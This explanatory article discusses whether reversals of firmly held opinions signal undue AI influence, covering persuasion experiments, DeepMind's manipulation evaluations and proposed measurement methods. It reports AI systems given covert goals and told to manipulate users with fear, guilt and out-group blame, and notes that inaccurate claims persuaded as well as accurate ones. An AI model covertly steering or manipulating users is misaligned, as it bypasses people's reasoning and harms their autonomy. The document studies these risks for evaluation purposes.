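# Reversal of strongly held commitments as a warning sign of undue AI influence

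## Why might abandoning a firm position be a warning sign?

Conversations with AI systems such as ChatGPT can change what people believe, and sometimes lead a person to abandon a position held for many years. People do not usually give up such positions easily. If a system's users do so often, it might be influencing them unduly, so the rate of these reversals might serve as a warning sign. The idea draws on research into AI persuasion and on older work in psychology about how firm opinions persist and change. It also has a parallel in law, where courts have long had to judge sudden changes of mind in people under someone else's influence.

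Suppose a retired nurse has opposed assisted dying for twenty years, argued about it with her children and written to her member of parliament. She then discusses it with a chatbot for fifteen minutes, and by the end she would vote to legalise it. Real conversations of about this length do change people's positions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy, then had them exchange messages with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it. The human persuaders, who ranged from laypeople to champion debaters, won over 24 to 34%. These opponents included people with mild opinions as well as firm ones, so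 the nurse would presumably have been harder to persuade than most.

Some people keep a firm position after an AI argues against it. In TechRadar's *I asked ChatGPT to change my mind about something I strongly believed*, the journalist Becca Caddy describes asking ChatGPT to convince her that humans should hand more decisions over to AI. She thought several of its points were fair but kept her view.

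### Stances, strength and influence

A stance is the side a person takes on a question, and attitude strength is how firmly they hold it. The nurse's stance is against legalisation. The table lists five of the ways psychologists judge attitude strength.

| Measure | What it captures | The nurse before the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | How sure the person is of being right | She has no doubt that legalisation would be a mistake |
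| Importance | How much the person cares about the question | It is one of the few issues that decide her vote |
| Moral conviction | Whether the person sees a matter of right and wrong | She thinks it wrong to help a patient die, whatever the practical benefits |
| Extremity | How far the stance lies from neutral | She puts her support at 5 out of 100 |
| Stability | Whether the person's answer stays the same over time | She gave the same answer ten years ago |

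These measures are only loosely correlated. In *Attitudes*, a review of the field, Tormala and Rucker (2025) point out that people can hold an extreme view and still be easy to talk out of it. They cite the psychologist William McGuire's work in the 1960s on beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as the usefulness of brushing one's teeth daily. People endorsed these beliefs in the strongest terms but readily gave way to arguments against them, because they had never had to defend them. A high rating on one measure is therefore a poor guide to how firm a commitment is. A firm commitment is a stance that rates high on several measures and that the person held before the conversation began.

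A shift is any movement on the scale, and a reversal is a move from one side of the question to the other. If the nurse went from 5 to 35, she would have shifted a long way without reversing, while a neighbour who went from 48 to 52 would have reversed with hardly any shift. People's own reports don't make the difference clear. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark for the influence of AI on users' views, reports that 44% of participants who discussed US political issues with an AI system said the conversation had changed their views, but the average movement was under one point on a scale from 0 to 10. A stricter measure is the reversal rate, which is the share of people who opposed a position beforehand and support it afterwards.

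Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether through honest argument or trickery. A chatbot that shows the nurse accurate figures on how safeguards have worked abroad is trying to persuade her. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. If the chatbot made those figures up, or played on her guilt about patients who had died in pain, it would be manipulating her. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, and call the honest kind "rational persuasion". *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that the user cannot see.

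Undue influence is influence that displaces a person's own judgment, often through trust, dependence or pressure. The legal tests for it are narrower. Suppose the nurse had talked to the chatbot every night since her husband died, and adopted its opinion on assisted dying simply because it was the chatbot's. That would be undue influence even if everything the chatbot told her was true.

### The argument in four steps

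The case for treating reversals as a warning sign runs as follows:

1. Firm commitments rarely reverse under ordinary influence.
2. A reversal rate above the ordinary one therefore shows unusually strong influence.
3. Unusually strong influence is more likely than ordinary influence to be undue.
4. So raised reversal rates are evidence of undue influence.

Nobody seems to have proposed this exact signal, but some existing measures come close. For example, Akbulut and colleagues count "belief flips" and compare them with a baseline without AI, though they include anyone who switches sides, however weakly that person held the original view. *CogManip* (2026) scores how well a user keeps an original stance and independent judgment. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* treats belief shift as an effect of manipulation.

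**Firm commitments rarely reverse.** In 1995, Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty defined a strong attitude as one that lasts, resists change and affects how a person thinks and acts. *Attitude Strength* (Petty, Siev and Briñol, 2023) traces the resistance to the knowledge and certainty that usually come with strength. Knowledge equips people to argue back, and certainty motivates them to. Ties to the rest of a person's thinking matter as well. The nurse could not drop her opposition without unsettling her beliefs about medicine and her sense of what kind of nurse she was. *Attitude Strength and Resistance Processes* (1995) calls such ties embeddedness, and reports that people with highly embedded attitudes sought out more information and remembered it selectively. People highly committed to their position judged evidence selectively and moved further toward the extreme. Twenty years of family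 arguments have also given the nurse answers that McGuire's toothbrushers lacked.

Research on AI partly supports this. In the experiment in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), the more confident participants were in their initial belief, the less likely they were to change sides after reading an AI system's response. This shows that confident people change sides less often than others, but not that they rarely do.

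The 1995 definition can also make the argument circular. If "firm" means "resistant to change", then firm commitments rarely reverse by definition, and anyone who does reverse was never firm. To test whether firm commitments rarely reverse, researchers have to measure certainty, importance and the other signs of firmness in advance, then count how many people later change sides with no AI involved.

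Anyone who treats a reversal as a warning sign also has to decide what counts as ordinary influence, because some ordinary techniques work better on strong attitudes than on weak ones. Petty and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read either moral or practical arguments against recycling. The more a reader's attitude rested on morals, the less effective the practical arguments were and the more effective the moral ones were. In another experiment, on gun control, people with strong moral views became less open to a one-sided message but more open when the message also acknowledged some good points on their side. Openness can fall well short of a reversal, but a chatbot that concedes a user's best point before answering it may be unusually good at moving firm people for that reason alone, even though a tactful friend would do the same. Caddy noticed ChatGPT doing something similar.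 It acknowledged her worry about the companies behind AI before turning it around, and it steered the conversation toward philosophy, where she was most willing to engage.

**A higher rate of reversals shows strong influence.** Showing this requires a comparison, because people may also change their answers between two surveys if they misread a question, guessed what the researcher hoped to hear, or were already wavering before the chat. A randomised trial can account for much of this by giving a control group a conversation on an unrelated subject. Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the UK's AI Security Institute, calls such trials the gold standard for measuring influence on people.

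Even a clean trial would not settle why a chatbot is persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued against participants' opinions on matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking with a person, others with AI. Those who believed it was AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. Few people have deep convictions about exercise times, so the result may not carry over to firm commitments. If it does, the nurse might never use the answers she had rehearsed on her children, and a high reversal rate would owe as much to people arguing back less as to unusually strong arguments from the chatbot.

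**Strong influence is more likely to be undue.** The argument depends most on this step, which also has the least support. Its obvious weakness is that good arguments are influential too. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, 29% of participants in one study reversed their position after talking with ChatGPT, moving from an inaccurate belief to a more accurate one. One of them gave up the belief that there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. Flagging that conversation as undue influence would presumably be a false positive.

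The persuasion experiments are harder to interpret. Hackenburg and colleagues attributed the AI systems' advantage over humans largely to volume. The systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited the systems to human speed and length, the number fell to about 12 and the advantage over coached debaters vanished. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart. This makes it hard to say whether the persuasion was fair, even though supplying people with facts usually seems to be.

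A more direct test is to make a system manipulate people and see whether reversals rise. Akbulut and colleagues came close to this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They gave two versions of the model a covert goal, but told only one to pursue it with manipulative tactics. In conversations about public policy, that instruction raised the share of responses with a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not significantly increase belief flips. In conversations about health supplements, the manipulative version did cause more flips. The connection between manipulation and reversal thus seems to depend on the subject, which makes reversal harder to use as a general warning sign.

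To settle the matter, researchers would need judges to rate many conversations as fair or undue without knowing who had changed sides, and then check whether the undue ones are concentrated where reversal rates are highest. *DeliberationBench* instead compared the changes AI causes with those in deliberative polls, where citizens discuss policy with one another. Its team argues in the Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that a close resemblance should reassure people about AI's influence. By that standard, a large change is not worrying if human discussion produces a similar one.

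**Raised rates are evidence.** "Evidence" here means only something that raises a probability. A reversal is evidence of undue influence if reversals are more common with such influence than without it, and the size of that difference fixes how much one reversal should count:

odds of undue influence after seeing a reversal = odds before × (probability of a reversal with undue influence ÷ probability of a reversal without it)

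Suppose undue influence makes reversals twice as common. Someone who put the odds of undue influence at 1 to 99 should raise them to 2 to 99, or about a 2% chance, after seeing a reversal. A single reversal can therefore be only weak evidence of undue influence, even if the argument for treating it as a warning sign is sound.

### Comparing models, monitoring products, judging a person

Reversal of a firm position is probably most useful as a warning sign when comparing AI models. Developers or government institutes can randomly assign similar people to different models, ask them the same questions and record beforehand how firmly they hold their views. Other causes of reversal will affect each group about equally, so a model with a clearly higher reversal rate will stand out even if nobody knows the ordinary rate precisely. Investigators would still have to read the conversations to learn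 whether that model manipulates people or just argues well.

Monitoring a product already in use is harder. Users choose their own topics instead of being randomly assigned them, and a company seldom has a record of what they believed beforehand. It does have the chat logs, and Gausen lists analyzing such logs as one way to measure influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, includes instructions for spotting cases in which AI has distorted a user's value judgments. One sign is a user who comes back to say that newly adopted values "didn't sit right" and blames the AI. The instructions rule out inferring regret that the user has not expressed. This reduces false positives, but the method would miss the nurse if she were content with her new opinion. A company might learn more from a sudden rise in apparent reversals after it updates its model, if the mix of users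 and topics stayed about the same.

Reversals are hardest to use as a warning sign when judging one person's case. The nurse changed her mind once, so there is no reversal rate to examine. Her family might reasonably take that change as a reason to ask what happened. To find out, they would need to look at the transcript, whether the chatbot's claims were true, and how much she had come to depend on it. Her own account would help but could not settle the question. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that chatbots shifted people's moral judgments largely outside their conscious awareness, so she might sincerely report that she had thought it all through for herself and be wrong.

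## How is a reversal measured?

Researchers measure reversals by asking people the same question before and after they hear from an AI system. If the second answer falls on the other side of the scale's midpoint, the person has reversed. Two published measures work this way, one from an academic experiment and one from Google DeepMind. Neither requires people to have held their initial position firmly, so a test for reversals of firm commitments would also need to measure how firmly they held it.

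### Belief switch and belief shift

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, 304 American adults each judged 24 statements. Half were factual claims, and half were opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Participants set a slider between 0 (certainly false, or complete disagreement) and 100 (certainly true, or complete agreement). The slider did not allow 50, so people with no opinion had to take a side. Participants then read a short AI-written response and set the slider again, with their first answer still marked on it.

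The researchers subtracted 50 from every score, which makes opponents' scores negative and supporters' scores positive. Let x be the result before the AI's response, y the result afterwards, and a the side the AI takes, +1 for the statement or −1 against it. The two measures are then:

- belief switch = 1 if x × y < 0, and 0 otherwise
- belief shift = a × (y − x)

A belief switch is any move across the midpoint, however small and in either direction, because two numbers have a negative product only if their signs differ. Belief shift is positive when a person moves toward the AI's side and negative when they move away. Suppose the nurse from the earlier example goes from 5 to 62 after a chatbot argues for legalising assisted dying. Then x is −45, y is 12 and a is +1. The product of x and y is −540, so she has switched, and her belief shift is +57.

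The researchers also sorted every trial into one of five categories. The examples in the table assume the AI argues for the statement.

| Category | What the person does | Example | Belief shift | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | Crosses over to the AI's side | 40 to 65 | +25 | 21.0% |
| Reinforcement | Already agrees with the AI and becomes surer | 70 to 85 | +15 | 28.7% |
| Weakening | Still disagrees, but less strongly | 20 to 35 | +15 | 9.0% |
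| Unchanged | Gives the same score | 30 to 30 | 0 | 22.1% |
| Deviation | Moves away from the AI's side | 60 to 45 | −15 | 19.3% |

The 21.0% understates how often the AI persuaded people, because it is a share of all trials, including those where the AI already agreed with the participant. The AI took the opposing side in about 43% of trials, and participants switched to its side in roughly half of those. Many of these switches were corrections, because the AI was always right on the factual claims. Participants weren't told this, but they earned a bonus for accuracy. They switched more readily on facts than on opinions.

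The deviations are more puzzling, since people moved away from the side the AI had argued for in almost a fifth of trials. Some of these deviations happened because participants misread the AI's position. When asked which side the AI had taken, they were wrong in 9.8% of trials. Three quarters of those trials ended in a deviation, compared with 13% of the others. When the researchers re-sorted the trials by the side participants thought the AI had taken, deviations fell to 12.2% and flips rose to 23.6%.

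Some deviations were complete reversals. Flips to the AI's side alone would have raised the share of trials in which participants agreed with the AI by 21 percentage points, but that share rose by only about 16. So in roughly 5% of trials, people who had agreed with the AI must have switched to the opposite side after reading its response. These cases count as belief switches but not as flips. Anyone measuring an AI's influence should therefore count flips and check that people understood what the AI was arguing.

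Which messages count as most influential can also depend on whether switches or shifts are measured. The experiment varied how confident the AI sounded. Compared with hesitant responses, very confident ones produced a larger average shift (13.2 points against 10.6) but no significant increase in switches. Neutral responses increased both. Participants rated the neutral and very confident responses as about equally influential (63 and 62 out of 100), so their ratings would not have revealed the difference.

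People with stronger initial beliefs switched less often, but this is partly because "strength" here means distance from the midpoint. Someone at 45 has to move six points to change sides, while someone at 5 has to move 46. Even if a message were equally persuasive to both, it would reverse the milder opponent more often. The researchers also found smaller shifts among people who started further from the midpoint, which suggests some real resistance. But this comparison has a similar problem, because a person who already agrees with the AI at 95 has only five points left to move.

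The experiment had no group that answered twice without reading an AI response. Some participants would presumably have changed their answers anyway, and the flip rate cannot show how many.

### Flips in Google DeepMind's evaluation

Akbulut and colleagues used a comparison group and far more people. They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. Participants gave a score from 0 to 100 before and after either exchanging at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro or turning over a set of cards with written arguments. Like the model, the cards favoured one side.

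In the policy studies, people gave their views on questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and in the health studies they chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. The researchers had invented the funds and supplements, so participants had held their preferences for only minutes. Flips in the finance and health studies show how easily an AI can change a new preference, but they provide little evidence about firm commitments. The policy studies are closer to the nurse's case, although they also put mild and firm opponents in one group.

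The measure, "flip in belief", covers only people who start out opposed to the model's goal. If the model is promoting facial recognition, a participant who starts at 40 and ends at 55 has flipped. One who starts at 60 already agrees, so the researchers instead check whether the belief has strengthened by at least half the remaining distance to full agreement, which here means reaching 80. They also check for strengthening in people who start at exactly 50. Flip in belief avoids one problem with belief switch, because it never counts a person who moves away from the model's goal.

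The bar is much lower for a flip than for strengthening, because the person only has to cross the midpoint. In the health studies, reaching the midpoint was enough, so someone who went from 45 to exactly 50 counted as having flipped, even though they did not yet prefer the other supplement.

The table shows how many people flipped in each condition, what share they were of those who could have flipped, and the odds ratio for each AI condition compared with the cards. Of the two AI versions described earlier, the one without manipulative instructions had instructions not to deceive anyone.

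| Subject | Cards | AI with a covert goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 174 (31%) | 232 (46%), odds ratio 1.83 | 263 (49%), odds ratio 2.10 |
| Finance | 153 (35%) | 314 (62%), odds ratio 3.05 | 327 (65%), odds ratio 3.44 |
| Health | 234 (46%) | 197 (41%), odds ratio 0.79 | 271 (55%), odds ratio 1.42 |

The odds of a flip are the number of people who flipped divided by the number who did not. In the policy studies, 232 people flipped after talking with the AI that had only a covert goal, and 276 did not, so the odds were 0.84. Among people who read the cards, 174 flipped and 379 did not, so the odds were 0.46. Dividing 0.84 by 0.46 gives the odds ratio of 1.83. A ratio of 1 would mean the odds of a flip were the same in both groups.

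Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. In finance, the manipulative AI flipped 65% of people and the cards flipped 35%. The AI's rate was less than twice as high, although its odds ratio was 3.44.

The odds ratios also depend on how persuasive the cards are. In health, the cards took the form of reviews from a focus group and flipped 46% of the people who read them, well above their rate in the other subjects. The AI with only a covert goal flipped 41%, so its odds ratio fell below 1. This shows only that the AI had no clear advantage over one-sided reviews, and it may still have influenced people. To measure its full influence, the researchers would have needed another group that received no persuasion. Because the odds ratios only compare the AI with the cards, the percentages are worth publishing alongside them.

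The team also tested whether people would act on their final view. In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition or donate part of their payment to a campaign group. Of those who talked with the AI that had only a covert goal, 39% signed a petition in line with that goal, compared with 34% of those who read the cards. Neither version of the AI significantly increased donations. These figures include people who agreed with the goal all along, so they do not show how many of those who flipped were willing to act on their new position.

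Manipulative instructions had surprisingly little effect on the outcomes. In the policy studies, they more than tripled the share of responses with a manipulative cue but hardly increased flips. The researchers compared the two versions of the AI on four outcomes in each of the three subjects: flips, strengthened beliefs, and two kinds of action. Only three of the twelve comparisons showed a significant difference. The manipulative version caused more flips in health and strengthened more beliefs in health and finance.

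Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the AI may have appealed to guilt when a person was already resisting. Another AI model counted the cues, and it was much less reliable on borderline cases than on clear ones. A low reversal rate therefore doesn't prove that a model avoids manipulative tactics.

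### Reversals in the Gemini safety reports

Google DeepMind already uses this kind of test when deciding whether a model is safe to release. Its safety framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to a degree that could reasonably lead to severe harm.

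Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier and smaller version of the evaluation, with 610 participants in the UK. Of these, 421 talked with a model that had been told to persuade them and given manipulative tactics it could use, while the other 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than the cards on most measures of belief and behaviour. It used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective. The results did not come near the alert threshold, which the company sets below the critical level as a warning.

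Google DeepMind kept the test for its next major model but published less detail. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a single result for belief change, a maximum odds ratio of 3.6, and gives the same maximum for Gemini 3 Pro. Readers cannot tell whether the figure refers to people who changed sides or to people who became surer of what they already thought. The largest effect is not always on changing sides. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the highest odds ratio for any belief measure was 4.76, for people who became more committed to the fund they already preferred. A new model could therefore make more people change sides without changing the maximum, if its effect on strengthening existing views stayed the same and was still larger.

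Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still lists manipulation as a risk. For some later releases, the company relies on existing results. The *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card*, for example, uses the evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the company describes as its most capable model at the time.

### The trouble with the midpoint

Both measures count a move as a reversal only if it crosses the midpoint. A move from 49 to 51 is therefore a reversal, but a move from 5 to 45 is not, even though it is twenty times as large and almost eliminates strong opposition. This is a serious flaw in a warning sign meant to detect the loss of firm positions.

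Starting positions also distort reversal rates for whole groups. Suppose a model moves every opponent of a policy ten points toward support. On one policy, 60 of 100 opponents start at 45 and 40 start at 20. The model reverses only those who start at 45, so the reversal rate is 60%. On another policy, 20 opponents start at 45 and 80 start at 20, so the rate is 20%. The model had the same effect on every person, but it looks three times as influential on the first policy. Randomly assigning people to different models solves this problem when the models argue about the same question, but not when someone compares reversal rates from studies on different topics.

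Many reversals are much larger than two points. In the experiment with 304 Americans, most people moved by 0 to 25 points, but a second, smaller cluster moved by around 50. The researchers attributed this cluster to people who changed sides. Some of them were probably answering factual questions, where learning the right answer can move a person from 20 to 90 at once. People may well cross the midpoint by smaller margins on moral and political questions.

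Replacing the reversal rate with the average shift would create a different problem. The average shift is four points if 100 people each move four points, but also if eight of them move 50 points and the other 92 don't move. An evaluation meant to find people who abandon firm positions needs a measure that distinguishes these two cases.

Another option is to apply Google DeepMind's rule for strengthening to flips, so that people have to cover at least half the distance to full agreement with the model. A person who started at 49 would then have to reach 74.5, which rules out trivial reversals. But the nurse, who started at 5, would only have to reach 52.5. The firmest opponents would barely have to pass the midpoint, while people who hardly had an opinion would have to go well past it.

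### A stricter measure of firm reversal

A better measure would establish that a position is firm before the conversation and require a clear change afterwards. One way to do this would be to count a firm reversal only when a person meets all three of these conditions:

1. **Firm on two baseline readings.** The person answers the same question twice, a few weeks apart, before talking with the AI. Both scores are on the same side and more than 25 points from the midpoint.
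2. **High importance.** The person rates the question 4 or 5 out of 5 for personal importance.
3. **A clear margin afterwards.** The score after the conversation is at least 10 points past the midpoint on the other side.

To count as a reversal, someone who starts as an opponent must score below 25 twice and finish at 60 or more. The 25-point cut-off comes from *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, which uses it to separate high from low initial belief strength. The importance rating and the 10-point margin are illustrative, and researchers might reasonably choose others.

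Each condition rules out a different kind of misleading case. The table applies the conditions to the nurse and some people she knows, who all oppose assisted dying at first.

| Person | Baseline scores | Importance | Score afterwards | Crosses the midpoint? | Firm reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse | 5 and 8 | 5 | 62 | Yes | Yes |
| Her neighbour | 44 and 48 | 2 | 52 | Yes | No, because he was never far from neutral |
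| A former colleague | 15 and 40 | 4 | 65 | Yes | No, because she was already wavering |
| Her nephew | 6 and 4 | 1 | 70 | Yes | No, because he hardly cares about the question |
| Her brother | 10 and 12 | 5 | 54 | Yes | No, because he ends up close to neutral |
| Her oldest friend | 5 and 5 | 5 | 45 | No | No, because she is still opposed |

A simple count would give five reversals among these six people, but the stricter count gives only one, the nurse's. The second baseline reading excludes the former colleague. Her first answer of 15 alone would have made her look like a firm opponent whom the chatbot had persuaded, but half of her shift happened before the conversation began. The second reading also helps exclude people whose answers vary at random from one survey to the next.

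The importance rating helps identify people like the nephew, who gives extreme answers about something he has barely considered. It would be best to ask about importance in the first survey, because people might become guarded if they say an issue matters a great deal to them minutes before hearing arguments against their view. The final survey, unlike the slider in the American experiment, should not show people their earlier answers, because they may stay close to them to appear consistent.

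The rate then has to use the right denominator:

firm reversal rate = number of firm reversals ÷ number of people who met the first two conditions

Suppose 500 people oppose a policy and 200 of them support it after talking with an AI, so the ordinary reversal rate is 40%. Of the 500, 100 started as firm opponents, and eight of those end up at 60 or above, so the firm reversal rate is 8%. Dividing the eight by all 500 opponents would give 1.6%, a figure that would depend heavily on how many mild opponents joined the study.

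Interpreting the rate also requires a control group of equally firm people who talk with the AI about something unrelated. If two out of 100 of them reverse anyway, the persuasive conversation accounts for about six of the eight reversals. The odds ratio would be about 4.3, higher than any flip result in Google DeepMind's evaluation, even though the AI reversed only about six firm opponents per 100. With numbers this small, a few people could change the result a lot, so a real study would need many more participants.

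Even the stricter measure does not count the nurse's oldest friend, who went from 5 to 45. Lowering the margin would not change this, because she never crossed the midpoint. Researchers could instead publish a second figure, the share of firm opponents who end up at 40 or above. It would include the nurse, her brother and her friend, who all gave up a firm position, whether or not they adopted the opposite one. A model with few firm reversals but a high second figure might be weakening people's commitments without replacing them.

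Researchers should fix the cut-offs before they see results. Otherwise they could choose whichever margin makes a model look safe or dangerous. They could also check whether their conclusions hold if they change the margin, say from 10 points to 20. If one model has more firm reversals than another at 10 points but fewer at 20, the evidence does not clearly show which is more likely to overturn firm commitments.

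## How often do people abandon firm positions without AI?

Some people who firmly oppose a policy will support it the next time a researcher asks, even if nobody has argued with them in between. Panel surveys, which ask the same people the same questions months or years apart, give a rough idea of how common this is. About one in ten American voters moves to the other party within two years. On many policy questions, a larger share change sides, but few of those changes seem to reflect a lasting change of mind. The rate is probably lower for firm commitments, though these surveys mostly don't separate firm positions from mild ones.

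### Changing party, vote or religion

Party allegiance is a useful case because many Americans treat it as part of who they are. Pew Research Center's *Voters Rarely Switch Parties, but Recent Shifts Further Educational, Racial Divergence* (2020) followed 11,077 registered voters for two years. Good Authority's *More Americans than usual have been changing parties* describes people whom the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, interviewed in 2016 and again in 2020. Pew Research Center's *How Changes in Turnout and Vote Choice Powered Trump's Victory in 2024* compares how the same people voted in two presidential elections. For religion, *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey in which 36,908 adults named their present religion and the one they grew up in.

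| Position | Period | Share who changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat or Republican, including people who only lean that way | 2018 to 2020 | 9% of each party crossed to the other | Pew Research Center |
| Democrat or Republican | 2016 to 2020 | About 10% crossed, and another 15% became independents | Good Authority |
| Presidential vote | 2020 to 2024 | 5% of Biden voters switched to Trump, 3% of Trump voters to Harris | Pew Research Center |
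| Childhood religion | Life so far | 35% have moved on from it | Alper and colleagues |

These figures include the effects of everyday persuasion, such as family arguments and campaign advertising. They also include people with weak loyalties. In the 2018 to 2020 panel, about 60% of consistent partisans said they followed politics most of the time, compared with roughly 40% of those who had changed party at some point. Firm partisans therefore probably crossed to the other party at a rate below 9%.

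The rate also varied widely between groups. 4% of white Democrats with a college degree became Republicans, while 21% of nonwhite Republicans became Democrats. If a company compared its users with the national average, it could wrongly attribute a high rate of switching to its chatbot when the cause was its mix of users.

When people's positions shift, they usually don't move to the opposing side. *On the within-person effects of political attitudes on outgroup animosity* uses two panels in which people placed themselves on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. Even among those whose answers varied, the vast majority never switched parties.

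Some published figures make switching look rarer than it is. Morris (2026), in *Yes, Americans are polarized. But that doesn't prevent wave elections*, criticises the statistic that 95% of partisans vote for their own party's candidate. That statistic covers only people who identify with the party now, so it leaves out those who have already left. A base rate for reversals has to include everyone who originally held the position.

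Over longer periods, many people leave the religion they were raised in. Most who leave do so by the age of 30, so a retired nurse who abandoned her childhood religion would be more unusual than a student who did. Leaving is less common among people from highly religious homes, but 18% of them no longer identify with their childhood religion, compared with 53% of people from the least religious homes. These figures rely on people's memories of their upbringing, and those who left a religion may remember it differently from those who stayed.

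### Answers that change at random

Policy opinions are much less stable than party loyalty. The political scientist Philip Converse showed this in 1964, using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 35% of people changed sides between two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance alone.

Converse argued that many of the people who switched sides had no opinion to change. If people without an opinion answer as if by coin toss, half of them will give the same answer both times by chance. So if seven people in 20 switched, about 14 of the 20 would have been guessing.

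To test the idea, he looked at how well earlier answers predicted later ones. If people gradually change their minds, an answer from two years ago should predict today's better than an answer from four years ago, but in general it did not. The pattern fitted a population in which some people had perfectly stable opinions and the rest answered at random. The fit was almost perfect for a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity. He thought fewer than a fifth of Americans had a real opinion on that question. The fit was somewhat worse for other questions, which he took as a sign that a few people had genuinely changed their minds.

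*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* rejects the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans have true attitudes, partly because answers can vary around a real attitude. Someone who mildly favours foreign aid might say yes to it after a news report about famine and no after one about waste. Whether people are guessing or hold mild views, they may change sides without any help from a chatbot, which is a problem for anyone counting reversals as a sign of AI influence.

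People's views are more stable on questions they care about. Converse found that people who had brought up a subject unprompted gave answers on it that were almost as stable as party loyalty. In *Attitude importance and attitude change* (1988), Jon Krosnick used data from the 1980 and 1984 presidential campaigns and similarly found that attitudes people considered personally important changed less over time than those they considered unimportant. Certainty is a less straightforward guide to stability. *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability* reports that among Florida voters, the link between certainty and stable views on abortion depended on how mixed a voter's feelings were.

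### How many changes last?

A third interview can help to separate lasting changes from temporary ones. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, analysed 183 questions and scales from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same adults three times over four years. They compared two accounts of how people answer. In the "active updating" model, people revise their views and carry on from the new position. In the "settled dispositions" model, each person has a fixed tendency and any departure from it is temporary. A single equation covers both:

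expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant, and β measures how predictable the answers are overall. The key term, φ, is the weight on the more recent of the two earlier answers. If φ is 0.5, the two earlier answers are equally informative, as they would be if people's answers only fluctuated around a fixed position. If φ is 1, the first answer adds no information, because people's positions have since changed. For most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6.

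One question was whether a woman who became pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 (11%) changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes were temporary, the first answer was as likely to be the unusual one as the second, so about half of the 257, or 129 people, should have repeated their new answer at the third interview. The actual number was 147. Kiley and Vaisey treat the difference of about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

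This may be an underestimate. The total would also be 147 if 37 people had changed for good and half of the other 220 had repeated their new answer by chance. But 37 people are only 1.6% of the sample, far fewer than the 11% who changed sides between two interviews.

Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change in less than 1% of people on most of the 183 questions, and in no more than 5% on any question. They found no evidence of lasting change on 75 questions, including many about abortion, civil liberties, race and gender.

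The exceptions show some ordinary reasons for a reversal. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, during years when Barack Obama and other leading Democrats came out in favour of same-sex marriage. Confidence in the executive branch changed most, but a new president had taken office between interviews, so people were judging a different administration. On some questions, including whether doctors should be allowed to let terminally ill patients die, lasting change appeared only among people aged 30 or under.

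Four years may be too short to catch other causes. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) disputes the view that lasting change is rare after early adulthood, citing evidence from longer panels that attitudes and values change after major life transitions. This makes it harder to monitor chatbots already in use. For example, losing a spouse might change a person's views and also lead them to spend their evenings talking with a chatbot, so the company would see reversals that its product had not caused.

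### Regression to the mean

Even if a person's view never changes, their answers will differ a little from day to day. The nurse might put her support for assisted dying at 5 out of 100 after reading about a case that upset her, and at 15 in an ordinary week. Researchers who select people for extreme scores will catch many of them on days when their answers were more extreme than usual. The next time, the group's scores will tend to be closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean:

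expected retest = mean + reliability × (first score − mean)

Reliability measures how closely two sets of answers from the same people agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.94 between the two sets of answers from a control group that did not talk with AI. If the average score is 50 and an opponent first scores 5, which is 45 points below average, the opponent's expected score on the retest is 50 + 0.94 × (−45) = 7.7.

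However, that group answered twice in a single session, when people could easily remember their first answers. A reliability of about 0.7 is more typical for a single question repeated after a longer gap. At that reliability, opponents who started at 5 would score 50 + 0.7 × (−45) = 18.5 on average when asked again. They would appear to have softened by 13.5 points, although nobody had tried to persuade them.

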